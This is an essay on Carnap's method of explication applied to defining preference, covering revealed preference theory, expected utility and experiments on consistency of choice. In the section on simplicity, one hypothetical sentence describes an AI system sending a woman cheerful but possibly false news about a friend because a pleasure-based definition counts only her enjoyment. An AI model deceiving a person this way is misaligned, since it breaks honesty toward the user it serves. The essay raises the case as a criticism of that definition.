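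Brun reads the 1963 replies as a clarification of Carnap's earlier account. Hanna considered only the earlier account and concluded that it was inconsistent. Whichever of them is right about Carnap, the later view is more useful for defining preference. On that view, similarity is a list of requirements that the definer writes for a particular task and that other people can criticise. Brun notes that this brings Carnap very close to Quine.

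### Does explication change the subject?

The best-known objection is P. F. Strawson's, in the same 1963 volume. He thought that to answer a philosophical question with a scientific definition is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart.

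Strawson held that philosophical puzzles trouble people who already know how to use the words involved. For example, the same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, which may lead us to wonder whether the object itself is neither. Measuring its temperature with a thermometer doesn't settle this, because the puzzle is about how the warmth we feel is related to the object. Strawson concluded that to solve such a puzzle we have to study the concepts that produced it.

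Carnap replied that people often only believe they know how to use these words. His example was Zeno's paradoxes of motion. In one of them, a runner must cover half the track, then half of what remains, and so on without end, so it seems she can never finish. Although people can state the puzzle in everyday language, Carnap thought they needed mathematics to solve it. The infinitely many distances ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to exactly one track.

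Carnap also compared everyday language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a microtome of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, who defended explication in 2007, nevertheless thought this comparison failed. According to Österblom, Maher objected that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, while Strawson's philosopher is like someone who wants to know how to use one, and Carnap offers him nothing. Österblom suggests that perhaps nothing could satisfy such a person in cases like Zeno's, because the everyday concept of infinity is inadequate there. This is a good answer for Zeno's case but not for warmth, since everyday concepts may well be enough to describe how an object feels.

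Maher's own defence, according to Brun, was the more modest claim that an explication can help even someone with Strawson's aims, by revealing ambiguities and suggesting arguments for or against claims that use the old concept. Brun thinks that many complaints about changing the subject only show that a particular explicatum is not similar enough for its task, as with the botanist's concept of a berry in the kitchen. The remedy is to state in advance which differences are acceptable. But he concedes that Strawson is right about inquiries whose subject is the old concept itself. Justus makes a similar distinction. If the aim is to describe the concepts people have, then philosophers' judgements about cases are relevant evidence, along with surveys and linguistic research. If the aim is to improve those concepts, the way people use them now doesn't show that they should continue to use them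 that way.

The objection therefore still applies to a study of what people mean by "prefers", and to puzzles about the ordinary concept, such as how a smoker can prefer to stop smoking and yet continue. If we define preference as whatever a person chooses, this puzzle disappears only because we can no longer state it.

It also applies to arguments that start with the new concept and end with the old one. Suppose an economist defines people's preferences as their patterns of choices, and proves that a certain market gives people what they prefer. If he then concludes that the market gives people what they think best, he needs evidence that these people mostly choose what they think best, because his proof only covers what they choose. Someone who only forecasts sales doesn't need this evidence, because her conclusion is about purchases.

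### The paradox of analysis

Strawson's complaint is closely related to an older puzzle, which C. H. Langford named the *paradox of analysis* in a 1942 discussion of the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore required an analysis to have the same meaning as the concept it analyses. Suppose someone proposes that to prefer A to B is to judge A better than B. This analysis seems to fail whether or not "judges better" means the same as "prefers". If it does, the analysis seems to tell us nothing we didn't already know, and if it doesn't, the analysis is about a different concept.

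An explicator can accept that her new concept differs from the old one. She never promised to preserve the old meaning, and her definition fails only if it doesn't meet the conditions she set for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when an old concept leads to contradictions, the new one *should* differ from it. But this answer doesn't help a philosopher who wants to understand the old concept rather than replace it. Restricting himself to ordinary language doesn't help either, because his analysis will still either match the concept or not.

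Strawson gave a different answer in a later book, which Justus quotes. We can use a concept without knowing the principles that govern it, just as we speak our native language grammatically without being able to state its rules. An accurate analysis could therefore still teach us something, as a grammar book does. This answer seems reasonable as long as there are principles to find, but Justus mentions psychological experiments suggesting that people apply many concepts by comparing things with typical examples rather than by following strict rules.

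An explicatum can be worthwhile even if it has exactly the same meaning as the old concept. Brun points out that it connects the concept to a theory, so people can use it to state generalisations they could not state before.

### Similarity conditions for preference

Brun sorts similarity conditions into three kinds: verdicts on examples, structural properties of the new concept, and its relations to other concepts. The structural conditions for preference have to be argued for, because it isn't obvious whether a definition should guarantee that preferences are transitive.

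With the scratch test for minerals, we learn by observation whether "harder than" is transitive. We could treat preference the same way, or build transitivity into the definition, so that a set of attitudes counts as a person's preferences only if it is transitive. The second option would bring an economist closer to having a utility function for everyone the definition covers, but the economist would still have to assume completeness separately.

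But the stamp collector's preferences form a cycle, and when asked about any two of the stamps, she answers as readily as the visitor who picks tea. A definition that required transitivity would have to deny at least one of these preferences, although each looks like a clear case. It would also make "preferences are transitive" true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

Davidson would reply that if her answers form cycles, it is unclear what we are measuring. That is plausible if all her answers do, but much less so if she has one cycle among a thousand stamps. It is therefore better to leave transitivity out of the definition and test how far people's preferences satisfy it. Economists can still assume it for a particular group and test the assumption, and philosophers can still argue that rational people ought to satisfy it. The same goes for completeness, because a person may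 have no view about how the pyramids compare with the panda.

The following conditions are a starting point for judging any definition of preference. A definer may drop one, but she should say which and what she gains by doing so.

Verdicts on the test cases:

- The tea drinker, the paralysed patient and the woman with the distant friend all have the preferences that speakers ascribe to them.
- The man with the petrol does not prefer drinking petrol to drinking nothing, and the blink does not express a preference.
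- The guest who leaves the last apple is not inconsistent, whichever way the definition describes her preference.
- The definition may give either verdict on what the smoker prefers, but it must not treat his smoking as proof that he is insincere about wanting to stop.
- The thermostat has no preference. This verdict is less firm than those on the petrol and the blink, so a definer needs less to justify reversing it.

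Structure:

- Preference relates two options, for one person at one time, as she understands them.
- If she strictly prefers A to B, she does not also strictly prefer B to A.
- The definition allows her to have no view about some pairs, and leaves it to observation whether her preferences are transitive.

Relations to other concepts:

- Together with beliefs, preferences explain choices. The man drank the petrol because he preferred drinking gin to drinking nothing and believed that the glass contained gin.
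- A choice can conflict with a preference. Someone who presses the wrong button on a vending machine chooses crisps while preferring chocolate.
- A person can be wrong about her own preferences. An employee may sincerely say that she would prefer to be promoted, and realise that she was mistaken when a colleague gets the job and she feels relieved.

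## Deciding how exact, fruitful and simple the definition must be

A definition can closely match ordinary use and still be useless. For example, if "prefers A to B" were defined as "favours A over B", speakers would give much the same verdicts with either word in all eight test cases, but the definition wouldn't help anyone calculate, predict or prove anything. Carnap's other three criteria (exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity) exclude definitions like this one, but each can be interpreted in several ways, and the definer has to decide how much of each she needs.

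### Exactness

Carnap wanted the rules for using an explicatum to be exact enough to fit it into "a well-connected system of scientific concepts". Such a system can be quite ordinary. One of his examples was the everyday words for numbers, and he recommended symbolic logic for philosophical explications only in special cases. Österblom reports that Brun found five separate requirements in Carnap's remarks on exactness:

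- The rules for using the new concept are explicit.
- The rules are unambiguous.
- The rules don't lead to contradictions.
- The new concept is no vaguer than the old one.
- The new concept draws fine distinctions, as a thermometer does between 20.1 and 20.2 degrees.

Brun treats the first four as necessary and the fifth as an advantage that only some concepts have.

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1952 that the rules must also show a concept's logical form. For example, a driver's probability of having an accident this year depends on whether we count her among all drivers or among drivers under 25. Older textbooks wrote about "the probability of an event" as if it depended only on the event, which led to paradoxes in which the same event had two probabilities. Preference has a similar problem, since "Jill prefers the wine" and "Jill prefers the water" contradict each other until we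 say whether her promise to stay sober counts.

The philosopher Arne Naess defined one sentence as more precise than another if every reasonable interpretation of the first is also a reasonable interpretation of the second, and the second also has others. For example, "she prefers tea" can mean that she enjoys tea more, that she would choose it, or that she thinks it better. "She enjoys tea more" has only the first of these meanings, so it is more precise.

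A sentence with a single meaning can still be vague, because there may be cases where we can't tell whether someone enjoys tea more. Österblom borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Ludlow between *sharpening* a word, which leaves fewer doubtful cases, and *narrowing* it, which makes it apply to fewer things. Narrowing a word doesn't always sharpen it. If we decided that only adults have preferences, we would narrow the concept but be no closer to knowing what the smoker prefers.

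In Carnap's example, zoologists improved on the concept "fish" by narrowing it. Brun's minimum requirement, that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one, also seems right for preference. Speakers hesitate about the smoker's case, and a definition that settled it by stipulation would be more exact, but it would be an improvement only if the answer were useful.

Österblom thinks researchers in less developed sciences need to pay more attention to exactness, because they can't take it for granted as physicists can. But he would also relax the standard. In fields that study people as cultural beings, a well-connected system of concepts may be neither achievable nor desirable, and stating the intended rules with some degree of exactness can be enough.

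### Whether preferences need numbers

Carnap warned that a numerical concept in psychology can be exact but useless. Psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, hoping to find laws that connected people's scores with other quantities. When they found none, they abandoned the concept.

The same thing could happen to numbers for strength of preference. Suppose an economist gives the commuter's bus the value 0 and her train the value 1. The commuter is indifferent between taking the bicycle for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the train and a 40% chance of the bus. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, so the economist gives the bicycle the value 0.6. The commuter is also indifferent between taking a taxi for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the train and a 20% chance of the bus, so the taxi gets the value 0.8.

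If these numbers measure anything beyond her two answers, we should be able to use them to predict a third. A gamble with a 75% chance of the taxi, and otherwise the bus, is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so she should be indifferent between it and the bicycle. If she instead requires a 95% chance of the taxi before she will give up the bicycle, this first prediction is wrong, even though the economist's rule for assigning numbers is as exact as before.

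Even if the prediction succeeds, it justifies using the numbers only for gambles. An economist who wants to say how much the commuter would lose if the railway closed needs further evidence that the numbers measure that loss. It is therefore safer to define preference as a comparison first and add numbers only where they predict something.

### Fruitfulness

Carnap measures a concept's fruitfulness by the number of general statements it helps people to formulate. This can't be a literal count, because any concept that appears in one law appears in infinitely many. For example, if all piscis have gills, then so do all piscis in Norway, all piscis heavier than a kilogram, and so on.

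Some general statements follow from the definition alone. If we define a person's preferences as whatever she chooses, then everyone always chooses what they prefer. We can know this without observing anyone, even though it sounds like a law of psychology. We therefore have to judge how informative the general statements are, which depends on what we want to know.

Österblom objects that Carnap's measure is too narrow, because science has aims other than finding laws, and because generalisations with exceptions can also help us predict and explain. For example, "People buy less of something when its price rises" has exceptions, but shopkeepers can still use it. Other philosophers have proposed calling a concept fruitful if it leads to new knowledge, answers significant questions, or brings researchers closer to their theoretical goals. Pinder lets the purpose of the inquiry determine the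 measure.

For preference, there are at least three kinds of result to look for: theorems, predictions and usable judgements about welfare.

Theorems help less in choosing a definition than they seem to. An economist who defines preferences as choices and one who defines them as states of mind can both use the theorem that provides a utility function, as long as the preferences they describe meet its conditions. A definition is less fruitful in this respect only if the preferences it ascribes to people rarely meet those conditions.

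Predictions distinguish between the definitions better. If we say the man with the petrol preferred gin and believed he had some, we will expect him to put the glass down when he smells the petrol, not ask for more.

A judgement about welfare is usable if an economist can reach it with evidence she can get. Suppose we define people's preferences about a new dam as what they would want after unlimited reflection. This definition might give the right answer, but nobody can reflect without limit, so she would need some way of estimating what they would want.

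### Simplicity

Carnap wanted an explicatum to be as simple as the other three criteria permit. He ranked simplicity last because scientists have introduced many complicated concepts that turned out to be very useful. He thought simplicity matters mainly when several concepts seem about equally fruitful, in which case scientists usually choose the simplest.

A simple definition doesn't always lead to simple laws. "Animal that lives in water" is a shorter definition than the zoologists' definition of piscis, but a biologist who used it would have to add exceptions for whales to many of her generalisations.

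Österblom assumes that Carnap valued simplicity because simple definitions and laws are easier to use. Simplicity also offers some protection against cheating by adding an exception for each test case a definition fails. For example, someone could define a person's preferences as what she chooses, except when she drinks petrol, blinks or is paralysed. These exceptions fix three of the test cases but don't cover an unconscious patient or a man who drinks bleach.

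A definition of preference can also be too simple. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method for combining a person's many partial and sometimes conflicting preferences into one utility function. He aimed for an adequate method rather than an elegant one, and warned that seeking elegance could be dangerous if it sacrificed people's genuine preferences.

Some economists equated preference with expected pleasure. Their definition is simple, but it leaves out preferences like that of a woman who wants her distant friend to flourish. An AI system that acted for her on this definition might send her cheerful news about him whether or not it was true, because she would enjoy it just as much either way.

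Armstrong also noticed that some people want their own values to be simple. This wish is itself a simple preference, so a method that favoured simple preferences could keep strengthening it at the expense of their other preferences. Carnap's ranking therefore seems right for preference. Simplicity can decide between two definitions that are otherwise equally good, but it isn't a reason to ignore something a person cares about. Simplicity also can't replace evidence, since it is provably not enough to identify a person's preferences from her behaviour.

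### Does fruitfulness conflict with similarity?

The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck argue that fruitfulness and similarity conflict. Similarity requires the new concept to match the old one, but fruitfulness requires it to produce results that the old one couldn't, which they think takes some mismatch between the two. They call the general problem the *paradox of adequate formalisation*. A formal account has to be faithful to its subject, or it would be an account of something else, but it is useful only if it also reveals something that people's informal understanding did not.

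One of their examples is the development of Aristotle's logic. Greek debaters used many kinds of argument, including analogies. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument covered only those whose conclusions follow necessarily from their premises. Of these, his formal system covered only arguments with two premises, made up of sentences such as "All A are B" and "No A is B". Each step made the concept more exact but left something out. Formal work on preference involves similar losses. A preference relation leaves out a person's reasons for her ranking, and if we also require completeness, we can't represent her having no view about some pairs.

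A formal method can work because of what it leaves out. Dutilh Novaes and Reck compare explications with simple statistical formulas, which the psychologist Paul Meehl studied in the 1950s. In a typical study, 14 counsellors predicted students' grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could consult school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

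The comparison supports their point about usefulness, but the students' grades eventually showed who had predicted them best. If a formula and a patient's family rank her treatments differently, there may be no later event that shows which ranking matched her own preferences.

Carnap could reply to the paradox that he never required a perfect match. Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept this, but answer that the tension remains because an explicatum still needs some similarity to the original concept to be about the same thing. They think the conflict between similarity and fruitfulness goes deeper than a trade-off like the one between price and quality when we buy a car, because the mismatch is what makes an explication fruitful.

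But we can learn something new from a concept without contradicting the old one. With an exact definition of preference, we can discover that the stamp collector's preferences form a cycle. She may never have noticed this, and we can tell her about it without rejecting any of her answers. Dutilh Novaes and Reck themselves describe the mismatch as a difference in what the concepts enable people to find out, rather than in what the concepts mean. Two concepts can differ in this way and still agree about every clear case. The criteria conflict only when adopting the more useful concept means changing our answer about a clear case, as with the whales.

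### Which criterion matters most

Carnap never ranked similarity, exactness and fruitfulness against one another. Österblom shows that Carnap's general descriptions of explication emphasise exactness while his examples emphasise fruitfulness, so later philosophers have disagreed about his priorities. Jonah Schupbach thinks Carnap put fruitfulness before similarity, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck treat exactness as a means to fruitfulness. Erik Olsson gives some weight to all four criteria, including simplicity, and lets the purpose determine how much. For example, a programmer might need a very exact definition of knowledge, while another researcher could accept a rougher one that led to more discoveries. Pinder suggests choosing the most fruitful of the concepts that have enough of all four qualities.

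Österblom tries to settle the dispute by separating two purposes of an explication. The immediate purpose is to produce a concept that can replace the old one. The ultimate purpose is to gain knowledge by using the new concept, which may take many other researchers a long time. Carnap wanted exactness and a large stock of general statements because both help people gain knowledge, and neither is valuable in itself. Österblom holds that similarity and explicit rules are necessary for something to be an explication at all, while sharpness, fruitfulness and simplicity are among the qualities that make it a good one.

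This division suits preference well. Everyone who defines preference should write down the rules and keep some connection with the ordinary concept, but beyond that they can want different things. A designer of hospital software has more reason than a supermarket manager to insist on exact rules, because the software will apply them to patients who can't correct it.

### The criteria applied to intelligence

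In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) used Carnap's criteria to compare six definitions of intelligence, and then a seventh of Chen's own. Chen wanted a definition that allows a fair comparison between people and AI systems, and judged each one in words, without numerical scores or weights.

| Intelligence is... | Main strength, according to Chen | Main weakness, according to Chen |
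|---|---|---|
| what IQ tests measure | Exact, and fruitful in psychology | Excludes infants and others who can't take the test |
| solving complex problems | Simple | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| maximising reward | Simple | Nobody can fairly compare the rewards of people and AI systems |
| adapting to environments | Simple | Includes bacteria |
| learning efficiently | Testable | Implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up |
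| predicting accurately | Testable and simple | Includes weather-forecasting systems |
| predicting accurately and benefiting from it (Chen's definition) | Closest to everyday use | Slightly less simple |

The criteria help here by making the objections specific. Knowing that "complex" means different things to different people is more useful than hearing that a definition is unsatisfactory. Chen also requires every definition to meet a minimum on each criterion, which rules out absurd candidates. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

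However, Chen doesn't apply the criteria evenly. One objection to the prediction-based definition is that "prediction" means different things for people and machines. Chen's own definition keeps that word and adds "benefit", which Chen admits is partly subjective. Chen still rates this definition well for exactness because it captures more aspects of human prediction, but that is a reason to call it similar to the old concept, not exact.

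To judge fruitfulness, Chen asks whether researchers can afford to test a definition and whether the results match real-world performance. Chen treats these as signs of fruitfulness rather than as its meaning, which is reasonable because nobody knows in advance which concepts will lead to discoveries. A main point in favour of Chen's definition is that researchers can test it in simulated environments. But they already test complex problem-solving that way, and Chen rates the complex problem-solving definition poorly for testability.

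The verdicts on simplicity have the same fault. Chen calls the IQ definition complicated because the tests have many parts, but calls complex problem-solving simple because the idea is intuitive, even though a set of complex problems would also have many parts. The overall verdict in favour of the new definition is therefore unconvincing, although several objections to the older ones are sound. Chen also assigns no weights to the criteria, so a reader who cared most about exactness could accept every individual verdict and still choose IQ.

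Anyone comparing definitions of preference can avoid this by choosing one test for each criterion in advance and applying it to every definition. To test exactness, for example, they could give two nurses the same written definition and the same notes about a patient, and see whether the nurses agree on which treatment the patient prefers.

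## Defining preference by choice

A shopkeeper can see what a customer buys but not what she thinks of it. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of the consumer on purchases alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, most economists at the time thought nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson concluded that a theory based on it had weak empirical foundations. Economists call his approach *revealed preference theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest definition of preference in this style:

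A person weakly prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x from some set of options that also contains y.

A person strictly prefers x to y if she has chosen x when y was available, but never y when x was available. If she has chosen each when the other was available, she is indifferent. The definition is explicit, and an economist can apply it without asking anyone how she feels. A single choice can mislead, though, because someone who doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee still has to pick one.

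The definition is useful only if a person's choices are consistent. Samuelson's condition for consistency is now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose she chooses x when y is available. Then whenever she is willing to choose y from a set that contains x, she must also be willing to choose x.

### Testing purchases for consistency

When people shop, the available options are the baskets they can afford. Suppose Ada and Ben buy packets of coffee and tea in two different weeks, and each spends that week's whole budget.

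| | Week 1: coffee £1, tea £2 | Week 2: coffee £2, tea £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada buys | 3 coffee, 3 tea for £9 | 1 coffee, 4 tea for £6 |
| Ada's basket from the other week would cost | £9 | £9 |
| Ben buys | 1 coffee, 4 tea for £9 | 4 coffee, 1 tea for £9 |
| Ben's basket from the other week would cost | £6 | £6 |

In week 1, Ada spends £9 on three coffees and three teas. She could have bought one coffee and four teas for the same amount, so her purchase reveals a preference for three of each. In week 2 she buys one coffee and four teas, but she has only £6 and three of each would cost £9, so her choices satisfy the weak axiom. Ben's choices violate it, because in week 1 he buys a mostly-tea basket when he could easily have afforded his mostly-coffee one, and in week 2 he buys the mostly-coffee basket when he could easily have afforded the mostly-tea one.

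The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a cycle of three, like the stamp collector's. Beck describes how Hendrik Houthakker fixed this in 1950 by adding restrictions on choice. Economists now mostly use a version that Hal Varian stated in 1982, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. Basket A is directly revealed preferred to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more. A is revealed preferred to B if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. The axiom requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A was not cheaper than B when she bought B. This allows a shopper who is indifferent between two baskets at the same price to buy either.

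In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that any finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when there is a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good and gives every basket the shopper bought at least as high a number as any other basket she could have afforded that week. The function can also be continuous and concave, so that each further packet of a good never adds more utility than the packet before it.

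For Ada, with c packets of coffee and t packets of tea, one such function is the smaller of these two numbers:

c + 2t − 8 and 2c + t − 6

In week 1 she could afford any basket with c + 2t of at most 9, so the first number could not exceed 1, and three of each scores 1. In week 2 she could afford any basket with 2c + t of at most 6, so the second number could not exceed 0, and one coffee and four teas scores 0. Both times she bought a basket with the highest score she could afford. No such function exists for Ben. In week 1 he could have bought his mostly-coffee basket and had £3 left for more packets, so the mostly-tea basket would need a strictly higher number than the mostly-coffee one. His purchases in week 2 would require the reverse.

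Many other functions fit Ada's purchases as well as the one Afriat's theorem guarantees, and the proof doesn't imply that she consults any of them. The test is also too easy when one week's budget allows everything the other week's does and more, because any shopper who spends all her money will then pass, whatever she buys.

The approach is fruitful mainly because it supports predictions. Beck quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who say that economists usually estimate a utility function from the choices they have observed and use it to predict choices they haven't. Programmers do the same when they train software on clicks. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) points out that in an online shop they may see only which of several items a customer clicked on, but can infer a utility function from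 this if her choices are rational enough.

### Turning choices between gambles into numbers

Ada's scores are ordinal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get cardinal numbers from choices between *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery: a coin toss decides which of the two she plays, or some other chance device if the odds are uneven. Their theorem has four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are these, for any lotteries p, q and r:

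- Continuity: if she strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: if she strictly prefers p to q, she also strictly prefers a mixture of p and r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions. If she is indifferent between p and q, she is indifferent between the two mixtures.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states these axioms in a language that lets a computer check every step of the proof. But its version of continuity mistakenly includes cases where the person is indifferent between p and q. If q is the same lottery as p, this version requires some mixture of p with the worse lottery r to be better than p, which independence rules out. Only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy both axioms, so the definition fits almost nobody. The computer check does not detect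 this problem because it only tests whether conclusions follow from the definition.

By the theorem, a person who satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by *expected utility*. Each outcome x has a number u(x), and she weakly prefers whichever lottery has the higher sum of probability times u(x).

Suppose a contestant in a game show can win a car, a holiday or a small cash prize, and likes them in that order. The host can assign values to the prizes the way the economist assigned 0.6 to the commuter's bicycle. He gives the car the value 1 and the cash the value 0. He then offers her a choice between the holiday for certain and a gamble that wins her either the car or the cash, and varies the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of the car is 70%, the holiday gets the value 0.7.

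The axioms explain why such a number should work in other gambles. In a lottery with a 50% chance of the holiday, a 20% chance of the car and a 30% chance of the cash, independence allows the host to replace the holiday with the gamble she considers equally good. Her chance of the car is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55, so she should be indifferent between the original lottery and a plain 55% chance of the car. The expected utility of the original lottery is also 0.55.

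Real people often violate independence. Li mentions the best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have £1 million for certain than a lottery with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of £5 million than an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of £1 million has been replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. According to the independence axiom, a part that both options share should not affect which one people prefer.

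Even if the contestant satisfies every axiom, her 0.7 need not measure anything in her mind. She may expect to enjoy the holiday 70% as much as the car. Or she may expect to enjoy it half as much but hate gambling, so she won't risk ending up with the cash unless she has at least a 70% chance of the car. Her choices would be the same either way. The host also picked the values 1 and 0 arbitrarily. If he doubles all the numbers and adds 10, the car gets 12, the holiday 11.4 and the cash 10, and every prediction stays the same. Dietrich and List (2016) note in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that this arbitrariness causes no problem unless somebody treats the numbers as levels of satisfaction, for example to compare two people.

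### The last apple

The guest who leaves the last apple violates the weak axiom, even though she seems consistent. When the bowl holds only one apple, x, she can choose from {x, n}, where n is taking nothing, and she chooses n. When there is a second apple, z, she can choose from {x, z, n}, and she takes x.

1. She took x from {x, z, n} when n was available, so by definition she weakly prefers x to n.
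2. The weak axiom now requires that whenever she is willing to choose n from a set containing x, she is also willing to choose x.
3. From {x, n} she chose n, and she was not willing to take x.

The definition also misdescribes her as indifferent between x and n, because she has chosen each over the other. She has a definite view each time, and a small bonus, such as a biscuit, wouldn't persuade her to take the last apple.

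In Sen's second example, the chooser learns something from the available options. A visitor would rather stay for tea at a friend's house than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine.

The usual response is to describe the options in more detail. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, then the guest never faces the same apple option twice. She can consistently rank one of two apples above nothing and nothing above the last apple, which fits what most people would say about her.

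But the same trick works for anyone. Ben could say that buying tea when it is expensive differs from buying it when it is cheap. If we add the whole list of alternatives to the description of every option, no option ever appears in two different lists, so nobody can violate the weak axiom. The axiom then predicts nothing, because it never connects one choice with another.

To prevent this, we need a rule about which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed one in 1991, with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because heights frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home when he could have gone to Rome differs from staying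 at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Broome would count these as different options only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's rule helps the guest, since avoiding rudeness is a good reason to treat the last apple differently. It probably doesn't help Ben, unless he has some reason for wanting whatever is expensive. But applying the rule requires knowing what a person can rationally care about, which we can't learn from her choices. Sen similarly argued in 1993 that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims, values or motives. This is a bigger problem for defining preference by choice alone than a single counterexample like the guest.

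### Petrol, cigarettes and a patient who cannot choose

The man with the petrol chose to drink what was in his glass when he could have drunk nothing. If we describe the option truly, as petrol, the definition implies that he prefers drinking petrol to drinking nothing, which contradicts one of the firmest verdicts. We get the right answer if we describe it as gin, but that requires knowing what he believed was in the glass, which we can't learn just by watching him drink.

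A person's choice can also fail to show their preference when they are mistaken about what is available. The philosopher Francesco Guala imagines two men eating at the same pizzeria. One prefers it to its rival down the road, while the other prefers the rival but falsely believes it is closed. Both men made the same observable choice from the same two restaurants, but only the first prefers the one he chose.

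The definition implies that a smoker prefers to smoke whenever he lights up, which is acceptable, but his other choices raise a problem. Suppose he pays for a course to help him stop and gives his lighter away on Monday, then borrows a match on Tuesday. An economist could avoid inconsistency by treating these choices as revealing different preferences at different times. But she can't tell from his choices which preferences to count when she judges a tobacco tax. She can't take his smoking as proof that he never wanted to stop, since by the same reasoning the course would prove that he never wanted to smoke.

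If preferences are patterns in actual choices, the paralysed patient has no preference between the two treatments, because he makes no choices. Defenders of the definition can turn to what he *would* choose, but they have to specify the circumstances carefully. If he could move, he would no longer be paralysed and might not want either treatment. It is more useful to ask what he would choose if he could signal an answer and his view of the treatments stayed the same. That sounds right, but it relies on his view of the treatments, which is a state of mind of the kind the definition was supposed to avoid.

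The woman with the distant friend is a similar case, since she cannot make his life go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could ask people like her what they prefer. We could treat her answer either as behaviour or as a report on her own mind. Someone who wants to avoid appealing to mental states has to treat it as behaviour, but then it is hard to explain why saying "I hope he is happy" is evidence that she prefers him to be happy, rather than that she likes saying so.

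A blink and the click of a thermostat are also behaviour. To exclude the blink, we need to know which movements are choices, and the natural test is whether the person meant to make them. The thermostat consistently turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one, so it would pass the weak axiom more easily than most shoppers. Some philosophers accept that it therefore has preferences. The encyclopedia describes a view on which preferences are real wherever they help to explain and predict behaviour, including the behaviour of machines. This view reverses the weakest of the firm verdicts, but its defenders say it gives them a more general theory.

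The definition works well for the tea drinker and at least tolerably for the smoker. In the other cases, it either fails or works only if we add information about what the person believes, intends or cares about.

### How consistent people's choices are

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether two ways of revealing a preference give the same result. They offered 173 students pairs of gambles of roughly equal average value. One gamble in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one gamble from each pair and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble if they owned it.

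Someone who prefers the safe gamble to the long shot should want at least as much money for it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. Psychologists call this *preference reversal*. If both answers reveal preferences, these students preferred the safe gamble to the long shot, the long shot to a sum of money between their two prices, and that sum to the safe gamble.

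The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that this result didn't matter for economics. They suspected, among other things, that the students had no reason to think hard, so they paid some of their own participants according to their decisions. When these participants chose the safe gamble, they still put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for participants paid a fixed sum. Reversals in the other direction were much rarer, at around 13% among those paid according to their decisions. Random carelessness should have produced both kinds more evenly.

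In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed about two thirds of the reversals to people setting too high a price on the long shot, and only about a tenth to preferences that really formed a cycle. People probably overprice the long shot because having to name a sum in dollars makes them pay more attention to the dollars they could win. This is a bigger problem for the definition than for transitivity, because it means that the way someone asks can change which preference a person reveals.

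Results from ordinary budgets are more favourable. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. Participants divided points between two accounts, and the computer paid out one of the two, each with a 50% chance. The exchange rate between the accounts varied between budgets, like the prices of coffee and tea.

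Almost everyone makes some mistake in 25 decisions, so Choi and his colleagues used Afriat's index, which is the largest fraction to which we can shrink all of a person's budgets and leave no violation of the generalised axiom. Ben spent £9 each week when his other basket cost £6, so his violation disappears only if we shrink his budgets to two thirds, and he scores 0.67. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The Dutch participants averaged 0.88, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average for their choices to fit a utility function. People with more education or higher incomes scored higher, as did younger people and men. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth.

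This doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, because something else could cause both. But a trial in Malawi offers evidence that schooling can improve consistency. Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported in 2018 that girls randomly selected for a year of financial support at secondary school scored higher on tests of this kind four years later.

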